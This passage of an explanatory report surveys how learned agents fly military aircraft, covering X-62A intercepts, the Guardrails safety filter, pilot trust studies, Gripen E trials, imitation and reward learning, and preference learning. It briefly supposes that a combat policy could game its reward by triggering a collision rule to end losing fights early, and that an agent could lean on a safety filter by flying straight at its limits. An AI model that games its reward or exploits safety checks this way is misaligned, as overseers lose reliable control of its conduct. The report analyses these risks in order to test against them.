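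Next, the engineers let the agent fly the corrected simulator instead of replaying the recorded commands. This checks the agent and the aircraft together and can expose problems that do not appear in a replay, such as an agent that reacts to a small error by making a larger one.

A simulator can match the flight logs for the wrong reason. If the aircraft rolled slowly because it was carrying more fuel, for example, the engineers might correct a different setting and get a simulator that is right for that flight only. They can check by leaving one flight out of the adjustment and seeing whether the simulator predicts it, although with six flights they have few to spare. The logs cover only the manoeuvres that the agents flew, so they contain little data on conditions such as negative g until an agent pushes the nose down hard enough to produce it.

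### Why new versions need new evidence

Fast updates are useful to engineers but make the test record harder to interpret. If an event never happens in *n* independent flights, its true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95 percent confidence. For 21 flights without a safety pilot's intervention, that limit is 13 percent per flight. But if the team had changed the agent after every third flight, the limit for each version would be 63 percent. These figures are only illustrations, because the Air Force's claim about interventions covers only the dogfights, and the Air Force did not publish how many flights each version made.

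Some evidence carries over from one update to the next. The aircraft, the safety pilot's switch and much of the software stay the same, and a team that has handled ten updates well will probably handle the next one well too. Evidence about the learned policy is harder to carry over. An engineer correcting a line of ordinary code can usually see which functions use it, but retraining adjusts numerical values that contribute to every manoeuvre. An update meant to stop the pushed turn could therefore also change how the agent recovers from a dive.

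Developers can save many starting situations, run the old and new versions through all of them in simulation, and fly again where the two differ most. This is much cheaper than repeating every flight. But engineers adjusted the simulator to the old version's flights, and the new version may reach speeds and angles that the old one never did. Lockheed Martin says its engineers sent updates to the aircraft with confidence that the system "would perform as expected". That confidence is strongest for small changes to manoeuvres the aircraft has already flown.

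Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning for flight. This matters little for an experimental aircraft with a safety pilot, but a fielded weapon without a safety pilot would need a rule on when an updated agent requires formal reapproval.

### HAVE HEAT: an agent with a live sensor

In April 2026, in a campaign called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried a Legion Pod, a Lockheed Martin sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat without sending out any signal. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes how agents used the live infrared data to direct the X-62A towards an airborne target. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports that the target was a T-38, a small training jet, and that earlier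 tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs.

The X-62A made 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls them successful and says that integration and ground testing took three months. In each intercept, the agent flew the aircraft into a tactical position, with no weapon involved.

This was real progress on the gap Search had described a year earlier. An infrared sensor measures direction well but distance poorly, and it can lose a target that has little contrast with the sky. An agent trained on perfect position data may turn sharply when the reported position jumps, and the turn may take the target out of the sensor's view.

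The number 27 would be more informative if Lockheed Martin had also said how many attempts failed, how far away the T-38 started and whether it tried to escape. A jet on a steady course in clear desert air is one of the easiest targets for such a sensor. The company says the pod tracked the jet and fed data to the agent, so the agent probably received a processed track, not raw images. If so, a mistake about which object to follow would come from the pod's software, not the agent.

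The next upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and modern data links. An agent with both a radar and an infrared sensor can estimate distance more accurately, but it also needs a way to act when their readings conflict.

### Guardrails: what a safety filter can guarantee

An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot, so software has to do part of that job. In September 2024 the Test Pilot School tested a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62A, with 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits the filter enforced. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and reports the results. Andrew Singletary runs 3Laws, which sells this kind of safety technology.

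Many older filters leave the pilot alone until danger is close and then switch to a fixed escape manoeuvre. Guardrails blends the two gradually. It constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre immediately, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The smallest distance to any limit during that predicted turn is the safety margin, *h*. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

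final command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

The number β determines how close to the limit the filter starts to act. The next table uses invented values. The pilot pushes towards the ground with a command of 0.5 g, the backup manoeuvre requires 1.5 g, and β is 0.01 per foot.

| Safety margin | Backup's share of the command (λ) | Final command |
|---|---|---|
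| 500 feet | 1% | 0.51 g |
| 200 feet | 14% | 0.64 g |
| 100 feet | 37% | 0.87 g |
| 0 feet | 100% | 1.50 g |

As long as the margin is positive, the backup turn is a safe way out. When the margin reaches zero, the filter commands that turn, which is predicted to keep the aircraft inside the limits. This guarantees that an aircraft that starts with a safe way out always has one, whatever the pilot does.

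In the tests, the X-62A stayed within altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both. It also stayed out of a forbidden area when the pilot repeatedly rolled towards it, including in a ten-minute test that combined limits on area, altitude and g.

The aircraft stayed within the g limits less exactly. The filter kept its commands between 0.2 and 4 g, but the aircraft briefly went outside that range by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 test points as successes. They attribute the overshoot to the real controls responding in a more complicated way than their model, and say a small extra margin could remove it. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

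The proof applies to a model much simpler than the real aircraft, one that treats it as a single point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests the X-62A lost speed rapidly, and the filter had no rule against that. Singletary and colleagues point to research on other robots in which filters based on simple models still worked well, and the flight results support that view for the manoeuvres tested.

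The model also assumes that the aircraft is upright, with a bank of less than 90 degrees, when the backup turn begins. The Have Remy agents often rolled 180 degrees to avoid a missile. A filter for them would need a different backup manoeuvre, or would have to stop them from rolling so far, removing one of their best defences. However, the lower limit of 0.2 g would have blocked the pushed turn that surprised Wang.

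An agent may also respond to the filter less well than a human pilot, who feels the aircraft resist and understands why. If the agent was trained without the filter, its commands would no longer have their usual effect when the filter intervened, and it might respond with more extreme ones. Training the agent with the filter running should fix this, but the agent may then learn to fly straight at the limit and rely on the filter to stop it. The proof would still hold, but any flaw in the filter's model would matter more often.

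The version of the filter that flew in 2024 did not prevent collisions with other aircraft, although Singletary and colleagues suggest adding that protection. Alongside HAVE HEAT, the Test Pilot School ran HAVE HOLIDAYS, a project that put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. The project's results would help show how well such rules work with an agent in control.

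### Measuring how far pilots trust the agent

DARPA wants the pilots of future aircraft to manage the wider battle while an agent flies the plane. That works only if pilots check on the agent often enough to catch mistakes, but not so often that they neglect the battle. *ACE*, DARPA's description of the programme, lists four aims for human trust, which are to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" it. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because trust should fall if the agent performs badly.

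For early work on trust, the University of Iowa flew L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) tested nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot worked on a mission task while monitoring an agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The study compared the pilots' own ratings of trust with how often they switched the agent off, how much they checked on it and how hard they were working.

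The measures worked as possible indicators of trust, and a computer could calculate them during flight. Highland and colleagues note that they had not yet worked out how to tell appropriate trust from too much or too little. A pilot who rarely glances at the agent may have good reason to rely on it or may be complacent, and eye tracking gives the same reading in both cases.

In a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, pilots did combat tasks during real manoeuvres, with and without a system that helped them divide their attention. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, found that with the system, pilots performed their tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. However, the agent's control of the aircraft was simulated, so the pilots were not relying on a learned policy that might really fail. The better task performance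 is encouraging, but the higher trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

To detect misplaced trust, researchers have to vary how well the machine performs. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) did this outside ACE with 28 people, half of them pilots, in an F-16 simulator. The participants directed four uncrewed aircraft against air defences. Software gave each possible target a confidence score, and in some missions the scores were deliberately wrong. Such an experiment can show whether people keep following bad advice. It also showed that physical measurements can easily fail, because the simulator's metal shell blocked much of the data from the participants' wrist sensors.

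None of this research gives a single number for how much pilots trust the X-62A's agents. In early 2023, DARPA used simulators to test pilots' trust and planned further flights in the X-62A for later that year. Pilots' trust in an agent, like its flying, would need to be checked again after an update. A pilot who has learned when to watch the old version could look away at the wrong moment with the new one.

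### The Gripen E flights

Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, instead put Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, into a fighter already in production, the Gripen E. Saab (2025) reported three flights, starting on 28 May 2025, funded by Sweden's defence procurement agency. Centaur flew the aircraft in long-range combat and told the pilot when to fire. The weapons were simulated, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

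On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a real, crewed Gripen D. Saab says that the Gripen E tracked its opponent with sensor data, almost a year before the X-62A did so in HAVE HEAT. The team varied the starting distances and speeds, and sometimes cut off the data from the command system to test the agent without it. In the remaining runs, additional targeting data from a surveillance aircraft made the task easier than a fight with the Gripen's own sensors alone.

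Helsing (2025) trained Centaur by self-play. The company claims that Centaur gains decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours and already flies complex missions at a "human level", but it published no test scores with that claim. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported that the trial was inconclusive about whether the agent or the human pilot did better. Marcus Wandt, Saab's innovation chief, who flew with Centaur, said only that it was "not a given" that a pilot would win.

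Saab owns 5 percent of Helsing, Breaking Defense reported, so neither company is an independent source on the other's claims. Their statements are good evidence that the flights took place and that a safety pilot could take back control, but weaker evidence of how well Centaur fights.

The American and Swedish flights tested different skills. In a dogfight, a small error in the simulated aircraft can spoil an attack within a second. At long range the agent has more time, and success depends more on sensors, missile range and when to turn away. Centaur's training may therefore have transferred to the real aircraft more easily than a dogfighting agent's would. But each fight's outcome depended on a simulated missile, as in Have Remy, so an error in the missile's range could make poor tactics look good.

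Saab also argues that its approach is easier to put into service. Like the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Gripen E keeps mission software separate from flight-critical functions, so Saab says the tests need neither a military range nor an experimental aircraft. The separation limits the damage a bad update can do to basic flight control, but it does not affect whether the agent's tactics are sound.

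In November 2026, Saab revealed that it had been developing its own AI agents and testing them on the Gripen E for about two years. Peter Nilsson, its head of advanced programmes, said the agents were ready for operational use and the only obstacle was the Swedish customer's ability to absorb them (AIN, *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development*, 2026). He thought absorbing them could take "months, or single digits of years". *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) confirms that a Saab agent controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios.

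Saab now trains its agents at a new computing centre in Linköping with 1,152 Nvidia processors. The company says it can simulate a one-hour flight test a billion times there in the time its older computers took to run 1,200. This speed makes it practical to retrain an agent after every flight and to try far more random variations of each scenario. It doesn't add real flights, so the simulated hours behind each version will grow much faster than the evidence that the simulator is accurate.

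## The Brazilian air combat study: learning from reward and from pilots' recordings

Saab and Helsing have published little about how they trained the agents on the Gripen E. Researchers at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology have published more about their agents, which have flown only in simulation. Dantas and colleagues summarised the programme, a doctoral project completed in June 2025. The project trained some agents by reward and others to copy a pilot.

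The study is not a head-to-head test of the two methods, because the researchers used them on different tasks.

| | Learning from reward | Learning from demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Two-against-two air combat at long range | A low-level attack on a ground target |
| Source of learning | 500,000 steps of trial and error per training run | 30 recordings of one pilot |
| Output | A heading and speed about every five seconds | Pitch, roll and throttle commands at every frame |
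| Measure of success | Reward, length of fights, pilots' opinions | Match with the pilot's own commands |

Dantas and colleagues trained with rewards where they could write the goal as a formula, and with pilots' recordings where the manoeuvre depends on how an expert flies it. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same task with the same measure, such as how often the aircraft survived.

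### One learned node in a hand-written tree

In the combat task, the learned policy replaced a single node of a behaviour tree. Such trees became common in the 2000s as a way to control characters in video games such as Halo, according to Gorton and colleagues. The program runs through the tree from the top at regular intervals, checking conditions and starting actions. A simplified tree for a fighter might work like this:

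1. If a collision is close, avoid it.
2. Otherwise, if a missile is approaching, react to it.
3. Otherwise, if fuel is low, return to base.
4. Otherwise, engage the enemy.

Every node reports success, failure or "still running" to the node above it. Since all nodes report in the same way, developers can replace one without rewriting the others. The Brazilian team replaced only the engagement node. When execution reaches that node, the simulator sends a description of the situation to a separate program, which runs the learned policy and returns a heading and speed.

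This makes the system easier to inspect. If an aircraft turns away from a fight, an engineer can check a log of the active nodes to see whether a hand-written rule or the learned policy caused the turn, which narrows the search for a fault. The engineer can read a hand-written rule, but the tree doesn't explain why the learned policy produced a given action.

The boundary between the two parts also needs checking. A training fight ended when any aircraft was shot down or a more urgent node took over. The reward was negative whenever the enemy had the better position, so a policy in a bad position could limit its total penalty by ending the fight early, for example by steering close enough to another aircraft to trigger the collision rule. There is no sign that the agents learned to do this, but counting how often each rule interrupted the policy, and in what situations, would help rule it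 out.

The team published the code that connects learning algorithms to the simulator, so outsiders can inspect some of the work themselves. But the Brazilian Air Force's simulator and the recorded flights remain restricted, so they cannot repeat the experiments.

### A reward for the team

Each side had two simulated F-16s, each with radar, a data link and six missiles. The fights began head on, with the two sides 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. In one version, the policy controlled only the blue team's leader, while hand-written rules controlled its wingman and both opponents. In the other, a single policy controlled both blue aircraft.

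The policy received three numbers for each of five pairs of aircraft (the four blue-red pairs and the one blue-blue pair). The numbers described the two aircraft's orientation relative to each other, their distance apart and their difference in speed. The policy did not receive a map position or compass heading, so what it learned while flying north also applied when it flew east.

The reward had two parts. The first gave the blue team points when its aircraft pointed at an opponent and that opponent pointed away. This score was averaged over the four blue-red pairs and ranged from −1 to +1. A head-on meeting scored 0, whereas Lockheed Martin's shooter policies had received their maximum pointing reward for it. The second part gave extra points for a good angle on the nearest opponent, and more if the blue aircraft also had the speed to exploit it.

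The team average matters because one aircraft can be in a good position while the team as a whole is not. Suppose the leader is directly behind one opponent, for a score of +1, while the other opponent is directly behind the wingman, for −1. The other two pairs are even. If the leader were rewarded only for its own best angle, it would already have a perfect score and would gain nothing by helping the wingman. With the team reward, the score is 0, and the leader can raise it by driving the second opponent off the wingman's tail.

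In early trials with individual rewards, the agents pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. The team reward is a plausible explanation for the later cooperation, but these trials are weak evidence for it because Dantas and colleagues describe them as informal.

Neither part of the reward counted hits or survival. This reward shaping assumes that a team in a better position will usually win, which is plausible but depends on the missiles. An agent could still earn points for an excellent angle when its target was beyond missile range. The researchers plan to add a term for the probability of a kill.

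### Four algorithms and a review by pilots

The team compared four reinforcement learning algorithms, training each five times in both versions of the task. The training times below are for the version in which both blue aircraft learned.

| Algorithm | Main idea | Result | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) | Keep each change to the policy small | Highest reward | 6.3 hours |
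| Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) | Give a bonus for varied actions | Stable, but lower reward | 5.0 hours |
| Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3) | Use the lower of two estimates of an action's value | Early rise, then decline | 3.5 hours |
| Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) | Update one policy from several copies running in parallel | Little progress | 3.1 hours |

PPO was the best choice for this task with these settings. But the researchers left nearly all the settings at the software library's defaults, and some algorithms may gain more from tuning than others. Each algorithm also trained for the same number of steps, although A2C could have taken about twice as many in the computing time PPO needed. The ranking probably doesn't hold for air combat in general, since Lockheed Martin used SAC for PHANG-MAN, which reached the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials.

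PPO and SAC also produced the shortest fights. A fight ended when either side lost an aircraft, so a short one could be a quick win or a quick loss. Dantas and colleagues interpret short fights with high rewards as decisive engagements, which is reasonable, but the reward measured only position. Their summary does not include a win rate, which would have shown whether these fights were wins.

Brazilian Air Force pilots with experience of long-range combat then watched recordings of the PPO agents. They recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and changes of target from their own training, although nobody had programmed the agents to cooperate. Their opinion is useful because a policy that exploited a flaw in the simulator would often look strange to a pilot. But the pilots did not do a blind comparison with other recordings, such as those of the hand-written rules or of agents with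 individual rewards. People who expect teamwork may also see it when two aircraft merely happen to turn at the same time.

### Flat fights against predictable opponents

All the aircraft stayed at 25,000 feet during the fights. Real pilots dive to gain speed and climb to gain height, so a tactic that works at a fixed altitude could be a poor choice when the opponent can dive away. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not yet support claims about combat in three dimensions.

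The opponents followed fixed rules. If those rules always make an opponent turn the same way at a certain distance, a policy can learn to wait for that turn, and it will score well until it meets an opponent that turns the other way. The researchers warn of this risk and propose self-play as a remedy.

Other groups already train this way. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also keep their aircraft at a constant height but train them in a league of learned opponents. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes four stages of training. In the first, the opponents choose targets at random, and in the second they go after the learning agent. In the third, the agent fights itself, and in the fourth it fights opponents that use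 a policy chosen at random from the third stage.

A policy trained by either group would be a good opponent for the Brazilian agents, but the groups use different simulators. Different simulators also prevented Dantas and colleagues from comparing their agents directly with earlier ones.

### Copying one pilot's attack

The demonstration task was a pop-up attack, in which a pilot approaches a ground target at low altitude, climbs, rolls and dives towards it while trying to limit the aircraft's exposure. The pilot must hold planned angles in the climb and dive while correcting for wind. A Brazilian Air Force pilot flew the attack 30 times in an F-16 simulator, always from the same starting point. The researchers trimmed each recording to 39 frames, leaving only 1,170 frames in total.

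The researchers used behaviour cloning to train the network to predict the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle commands from the state of the aircraft in each frame.

The researchers set aside 30 percent of the recordings for testing. When they divided the training data, they kept all the frames from each recording together. This avoids the inflated scores that near-identical frames can produce in image recognition tests.

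They scored the networks by explained variance, or R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the pilot's commands and their average)

A perfect copy scores 1, and a network that always predicts the pilot's average command scores 0. The researchers tested one simple network, which takes a single frame as input, and two recurrent networks, which carry information from frame to frame and received five frames at a time. One set of inputs had seven direct measurements, including altitude, distance to the target, and pitch and roll angles. The full set added nine derived measurements, such as velocities and accelerations.

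| Network | R² with all 16 measurements | R² with the 7 direct measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.726 | 0.323 |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM), recurrent | 0.970 | 0.672 |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU), recurrent | 0.971 | 0.670 |

Without the derived measurements, the simple network lost more than half of its score, while the recurrent networks lost less than a third. Memory helps because a single frame doesn't show how things are changing. An aircraft banked at 60 degrees might be rolling into a turn or out of it, and the pilot's stick would be in a different position in each case. The simple network outputs the same stick position for both, so it learns something close to the average. A recurrent network can use earlier frames to distinguish them. If the bank was 20 degrees two frames ago and 40 degrees one frame ago, the aircraft is rolling into the turn.

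Gorton and colleagues describe a similar result in their survey. In one study, adding a memory layer to an air combat agent improved its performance substantially, especially when the agent had incomplete information. Information can be incomplete on a real aircraft because a sensor fails or an estimate of acceleration is too noisy to use.

Memory had a much smaller advantage on another measure, the typical size of the error. With only the direct measurements, this was 8.85 for the simple network and about 8.70 for the other two. Dantas and colleagues conclude that the recurrent networks follow the shape of the manoeuvre better but are not much closer in absolute terms. The three commands have different scales, so one command with large numbers may also dominate the average error.

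R² can also change greatly between stages of the same project. *Autonomous Pop-Up Attack Maneuver Using Imitation Learning* (Dantas, 2024) reported an R² of 0.73 for an LSTM that also learned from 30 recordings. The later LSTM reached 0.970 with the same number of recordings, though its average error was slightly larger, at 1.74 instead of 1.55. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing networks within one experiment.

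Even the best score shows only that the network can predict this pilot's commands from this starting point. Another pilot might climb earlier or roll more gently, and a network trained on both pilots' recordings could learn a compromise that neither would fly. Every recording came from the simulator, so the study has no evidence from real flight, where wind and control delays may differ.

### When synthetic recordings helped

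Thirty recordings are very few for a neural network, so the researchers generated more. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each example into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from the list. Given slightly different numbers, it produces new flights that resemble the originals. The researchers smoothed these flights, had experts review them, and added between 7 and 150 to the training data. The table gives R² for some of the results.

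| Synthetic recordings added | Simple network, 7 measurements | GRU, 7 measurements | Simple network, 16 measurements | GRU, 16 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.323 | 0.670 | 0.726 | 0.971 |
| 7 | 0.277 | 0.683 | 0.698 | 0.958 |
| 15 | 0.312 | 0.683 | 0.616 | 0.954 |
| 150 | 0.439 | 0.681 | 0.397 | 0.937 |

Adding synthetic recordings helped the simple network with only direct measurements the most. Its score peaked at 0.455 with 60 synthetic recordings, although its average error rose slightly. The recurrent networks' performance hardly changed when they used direct measurements alone. With all 16 measurements, every addition of synthetic recordings made every network worse, and adding 150 cut the simple network's score nearly in half.

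Dantas and colleagues explain that synthetic data help only when real information is missing, and otherwise introduce a mismatch with the real flights. The generator learned the attack only from the pilot's recordings, so it could not supply a new response to wind, for example. But it could introduce errors, such as a velocity that did not quite match the change in altitude. Those errors would do the most harm to a network that relied on velocities, which fits the results.

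It is unclear from the summary whether the generator also learned from the recordings used for testing. If it did, the synthetic flights contained some information about the test data, and the simple network's gain may be overstated. This overlap would not explain the losses as easily.

These results matter to anyone who buys synthetic combat data, because adding it to a dataset can make the trained model worse. The effect may depend on which sensors the buyer's aircraft carries. The only reliable check is to train one model with the synthetic data and one without it, then test both on real recordings.

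### How copying errors accumulate

The R² scores measure single predictions, each made from the pilot's recorded flight, whereas a network flying the aircraft has to choose each command from the situation its previous command produced.

Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of making a serious error at each of the 39 steps, and the errors are independent. The chance of completing an attack without any errors is 0.99³⁹, or about 68 percent, so nearly a third of the attacks would contain at least one error even though 99 percent of the commands were right. If the attack were ten times as long, only 2 percent of attempts would be free of errors.

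Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic. After one bad command, the aircraft may be lower or slower than it ever was in the recordings, and the network has no examples of what the pilot would do there. The next command is then more likely to be wrong too. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the worst-case total error from copying grows with the square of the length of the task.

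If a policy makes an error with probability ε in the situations that the expert encountered, it can make as many as *T*²ε errors on average when it runs alone for *T* steps. At each of the *T* steps, there is a chance of about ε that the policy makes its first error, and it may then get every remaining step wrong, up to *T* steps. Multiplying *T*, ε and *T* gives *T*²ε.

For the pop-up attack with a 1 percent error rate, the limit is 39² × 0.01, or about 15 errors in 39 steps. If errors were independent, the average would be 0.39. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Errors probably grow more slowly in most flying, because an aircraft can often recover from a slightly wrong bank angle.

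Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy runs by itself, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation the policy reaches. The training program adds these answers to the original demonstrations, retrains the policy and repeats the process. If the expert can recover from the policy's errors within a few steps, the number of errors grows only in proportion to *T*. In the landing experiment by Goecks and colleagues, participants who took over after an error supplied the same kind of example. The Brazilian recordings were complete before training began, so the pilot could not supply such examples.

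The 2010 theory counts each action as correct or incorrect, which suits a choice between left and right better than the position of a control stick. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error can be worse with continuous controls, growing exponentially with the length of the task even in a system where disturbances die out naturally. If an error grew by 10 percent at each step, it would be about 41 times larger after 39 steps.

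The proof covers smooth policies without randomness that learn only from the expert's recordings and choose each action from the current state alone. It doesn't cover policies that also use earlier states, such as the Brazilian recurrent networks, though this doesn't guarantee that they fly well. In simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues greatly reduced the growth of errors by having the policy commit to several actions at a time.

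They also proved that ordinary behaviour cloning works well if the expert's actions keep the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough. Thirty flights by one pilot from one starting point are unlikely to provide much spread. Recordings that start too low, too fast or off course would show the network how to recover, and might help more than further recordings of the standard attack.

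### Starting from an expert and continuing by reward

Reinforcement learning can also fill the gaps in a set of demonstrations, because the policy experiences the results of its own errors. The demonstrations in turn spare it much of the early search for a reward. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch* (2026), the journal version of the dogfight study that gave no success reward for ramming, combines the two in one formula:

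training loss = (1 − λ) × reward loss + αλ × copying loss

The reward loss falls as the policy chooses actions with higher expected rewards, and the copying loss falls as the policy's actions get closer to the expert's. The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses, and α brings them to a similar scale. In one version, λ starts at 0.5 and falls steadily, so copying matters less as training continues. In the adaptive version, the training program compares the expected values of the expert's action and the policy's own. It trains the policy to copy the expert where the expert's action has the higher expected value, and to pursue reward otherwise.

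The expert was a program that followed simple rules, such as turning towards the opponent and launching a missile after locking on. It supplied 20 successful fights containing nearly 30,000 pairs of situations and actions. The opponents flew straight, weaved or circled. The table shows how often each method brought down an opponent with its single missile.

| Method | Straight | Weaving | Circling |
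|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted expert | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copying alone | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| Reward alone, TD3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Reward alone, SAC | 99% | 98.5% | 76% |
| Combination, adaptive | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

The comparison with TD3 is the most informative, because the researchers built their combined method on it. TD3 alone learned to chase the opponent and lock on, but it usually launched its only missile too early and so rarely received the large reward for a hit. The combined method learned when to launch by copying examples, which raised the success rate from almost nothing to nearly 100 percent.

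The combined method also collected more reward than its expert against the straight and weaving opponents, but it did worse on both reward and hits against the circling one. The figures average the best results from four training runs, so a typical result may be lower. All three opponents flew preset patterns, which makes the task much easier than fighting one that reacts.

Another approach is to finish copying before trial and error begins. *Reinforcement Learning Agent for a 2D Shooter Game* (2025) gives a civilian example. The researchers stopped the copying stage after about 300 passes through the data, beyond which the network's error on examples it had not trained on began to rise. Reinforcement learning then started from a policy that could already win some games, and the win rate climbed quickly.

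For long-range air combat, Wang, Ru and colleagues (2026) combine guidance from demonstrations with the reuse of earlier strategies (*Advancing Autonomous BVR Air Combat*). They acknowledge that their method needs further testing in extreme situations and is sensitive to the simulator's accuracy. Demonstrations recorded in a simulator do not correct errors in its physics.

Dantas and colleagues have not yet combined their two methods. Combining them for the pop-up attack would require a reward that reflected the pilot's aims, including how much exposure was acceptable. The pilot's recordings could give the policy a safe start, but its later behaviour would depend increasingly on that reward. A pilot who approved the original recordings would therefore also have to review the finished policy.

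## Flight experiments that learn from human preferences

A pilot can usually recognise a good attack run more easily than describe one in numbers. Preference learning therefore infers the reward from people's choices between pairs of flights.

The clearest flight example is civilian work at the University of Zurich. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, to fly repeated vertical loops. For comparison, they also wrote a conventional shaped reward that gave points for speed along a target circle and deducted points for leaving the circle's plane and for jerky commands. This reward agreed with a human judge about which of two clips was better only 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, even though its criteria seem a sensible definition of a loop.

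### From a choice to a reward

The training repeats five steps:

1. The policy flies in a simulator, and the program cuts its flights into clips of 1.25 seconds.
2. A judge watches two clips and picks the better one or declares a tie.
3. A reward model, a neural network that scores each moment of a flight, adjusts its values until its scores fit the judge's choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to collect as much of the learned reward as possible.
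5. The improved policy flies again and produces new clips.

There is no reward at the beginning, so the policy first earns points for reaching situations unlike those it has already visited. This gives the judge some variety to choose from.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the total scores of clips A and B, then:

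probability that the judge prefers A = e^(*r*ₐ) / (e^(*r*ₐ) + e^(*r*ᵦ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the model predicts that the judge will prefer A 73 percent of the time. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 points gives 95 percent. The model therefore allows for mistakes and gives them a higher probability when the clips' scores are close.

The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice. If the model gave A a probability of 73 percent, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. The training program then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty, which raises the score of the clip the judge preferred and lowers the other clip's score. Over many pairs, the model comes to give high scores to whatever the preferred clips have in common.

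One choice contains little information. The drone receives 50 commands per second, so a clip covers about 62 moments, and the judge does not say which of them mattered. *AeroDPO* (2026), a study of drone navigation, calls this a severe difficulty for preference learning in continuous flight.

### Five reward models instead of one

The Zurich team mainly added a way to estimate how uncertain the learned reward is. They trained five reward models on the same choices made by the judge. When the models' scores differ, the choices so far fit several different rewards, whereas similar scores mean the choices have largely determined the reward.

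The method uses the average of the five scores, *m*, as the reward and their standard deviation, *s*, as the uncertainty. It replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with:

probability that the judge prefers A = Φ((*m*ₐ − *m*ᵦ) / √(*s*ₐ² + *s*ᵦ²))

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50 percent. Clip A scores 1 point more than clip B in every row of the next table, and only the uncertainty changes.

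| Uncertainty of each clip's score | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 64% |

If the judge then picks B, the penalty is much smaller in the last row than in the first, so a doubtful choice between two similar clips distorts the reward less.

The program also uses the uncertainty to choose which pairs to show the judge, favouring some on which the five models disagree. It gives the policy a bonus, on average about 0.8 times the standard deviation, for entering situations where the models' scores differ. The policy then produces flights that the judge has not yet assessed.

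This bonus makes sense in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but it rewards a drone for entering unfamiliar situations. A designer who wanted a real drone to avoid them would subtract the uncertainty from the reward instead of adding it.

Models trained on the same choices tend to become alike, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right. To prevent this, before each round of training the program restarts the model that did worst on the newest choices. It also keeps the average standard deviation close to a value the researchers set in advance. The uncertainty can therefore show where the models' predictions are less certain than elsewhere, but not how likely they are to be wrong.

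### Test scores and real flights

To compare methods, Merk and colleagues used a simulated judge, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher shaped reward. Each method received 1,000 of the judge's choices, and the researchers repeated the training three times.

| Training method | Average best score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward, no preferences | 432.4 | 190.8 |
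| Standard preference learning | 238.9 | 157.5 |
| With the uncertainty formula | 281.0 | 187.4 |
| With the formula and the bonus | 153.9 | 174.2 |
| With the formula, bonus and restarts (full method) | 382.4 | 80.8 |

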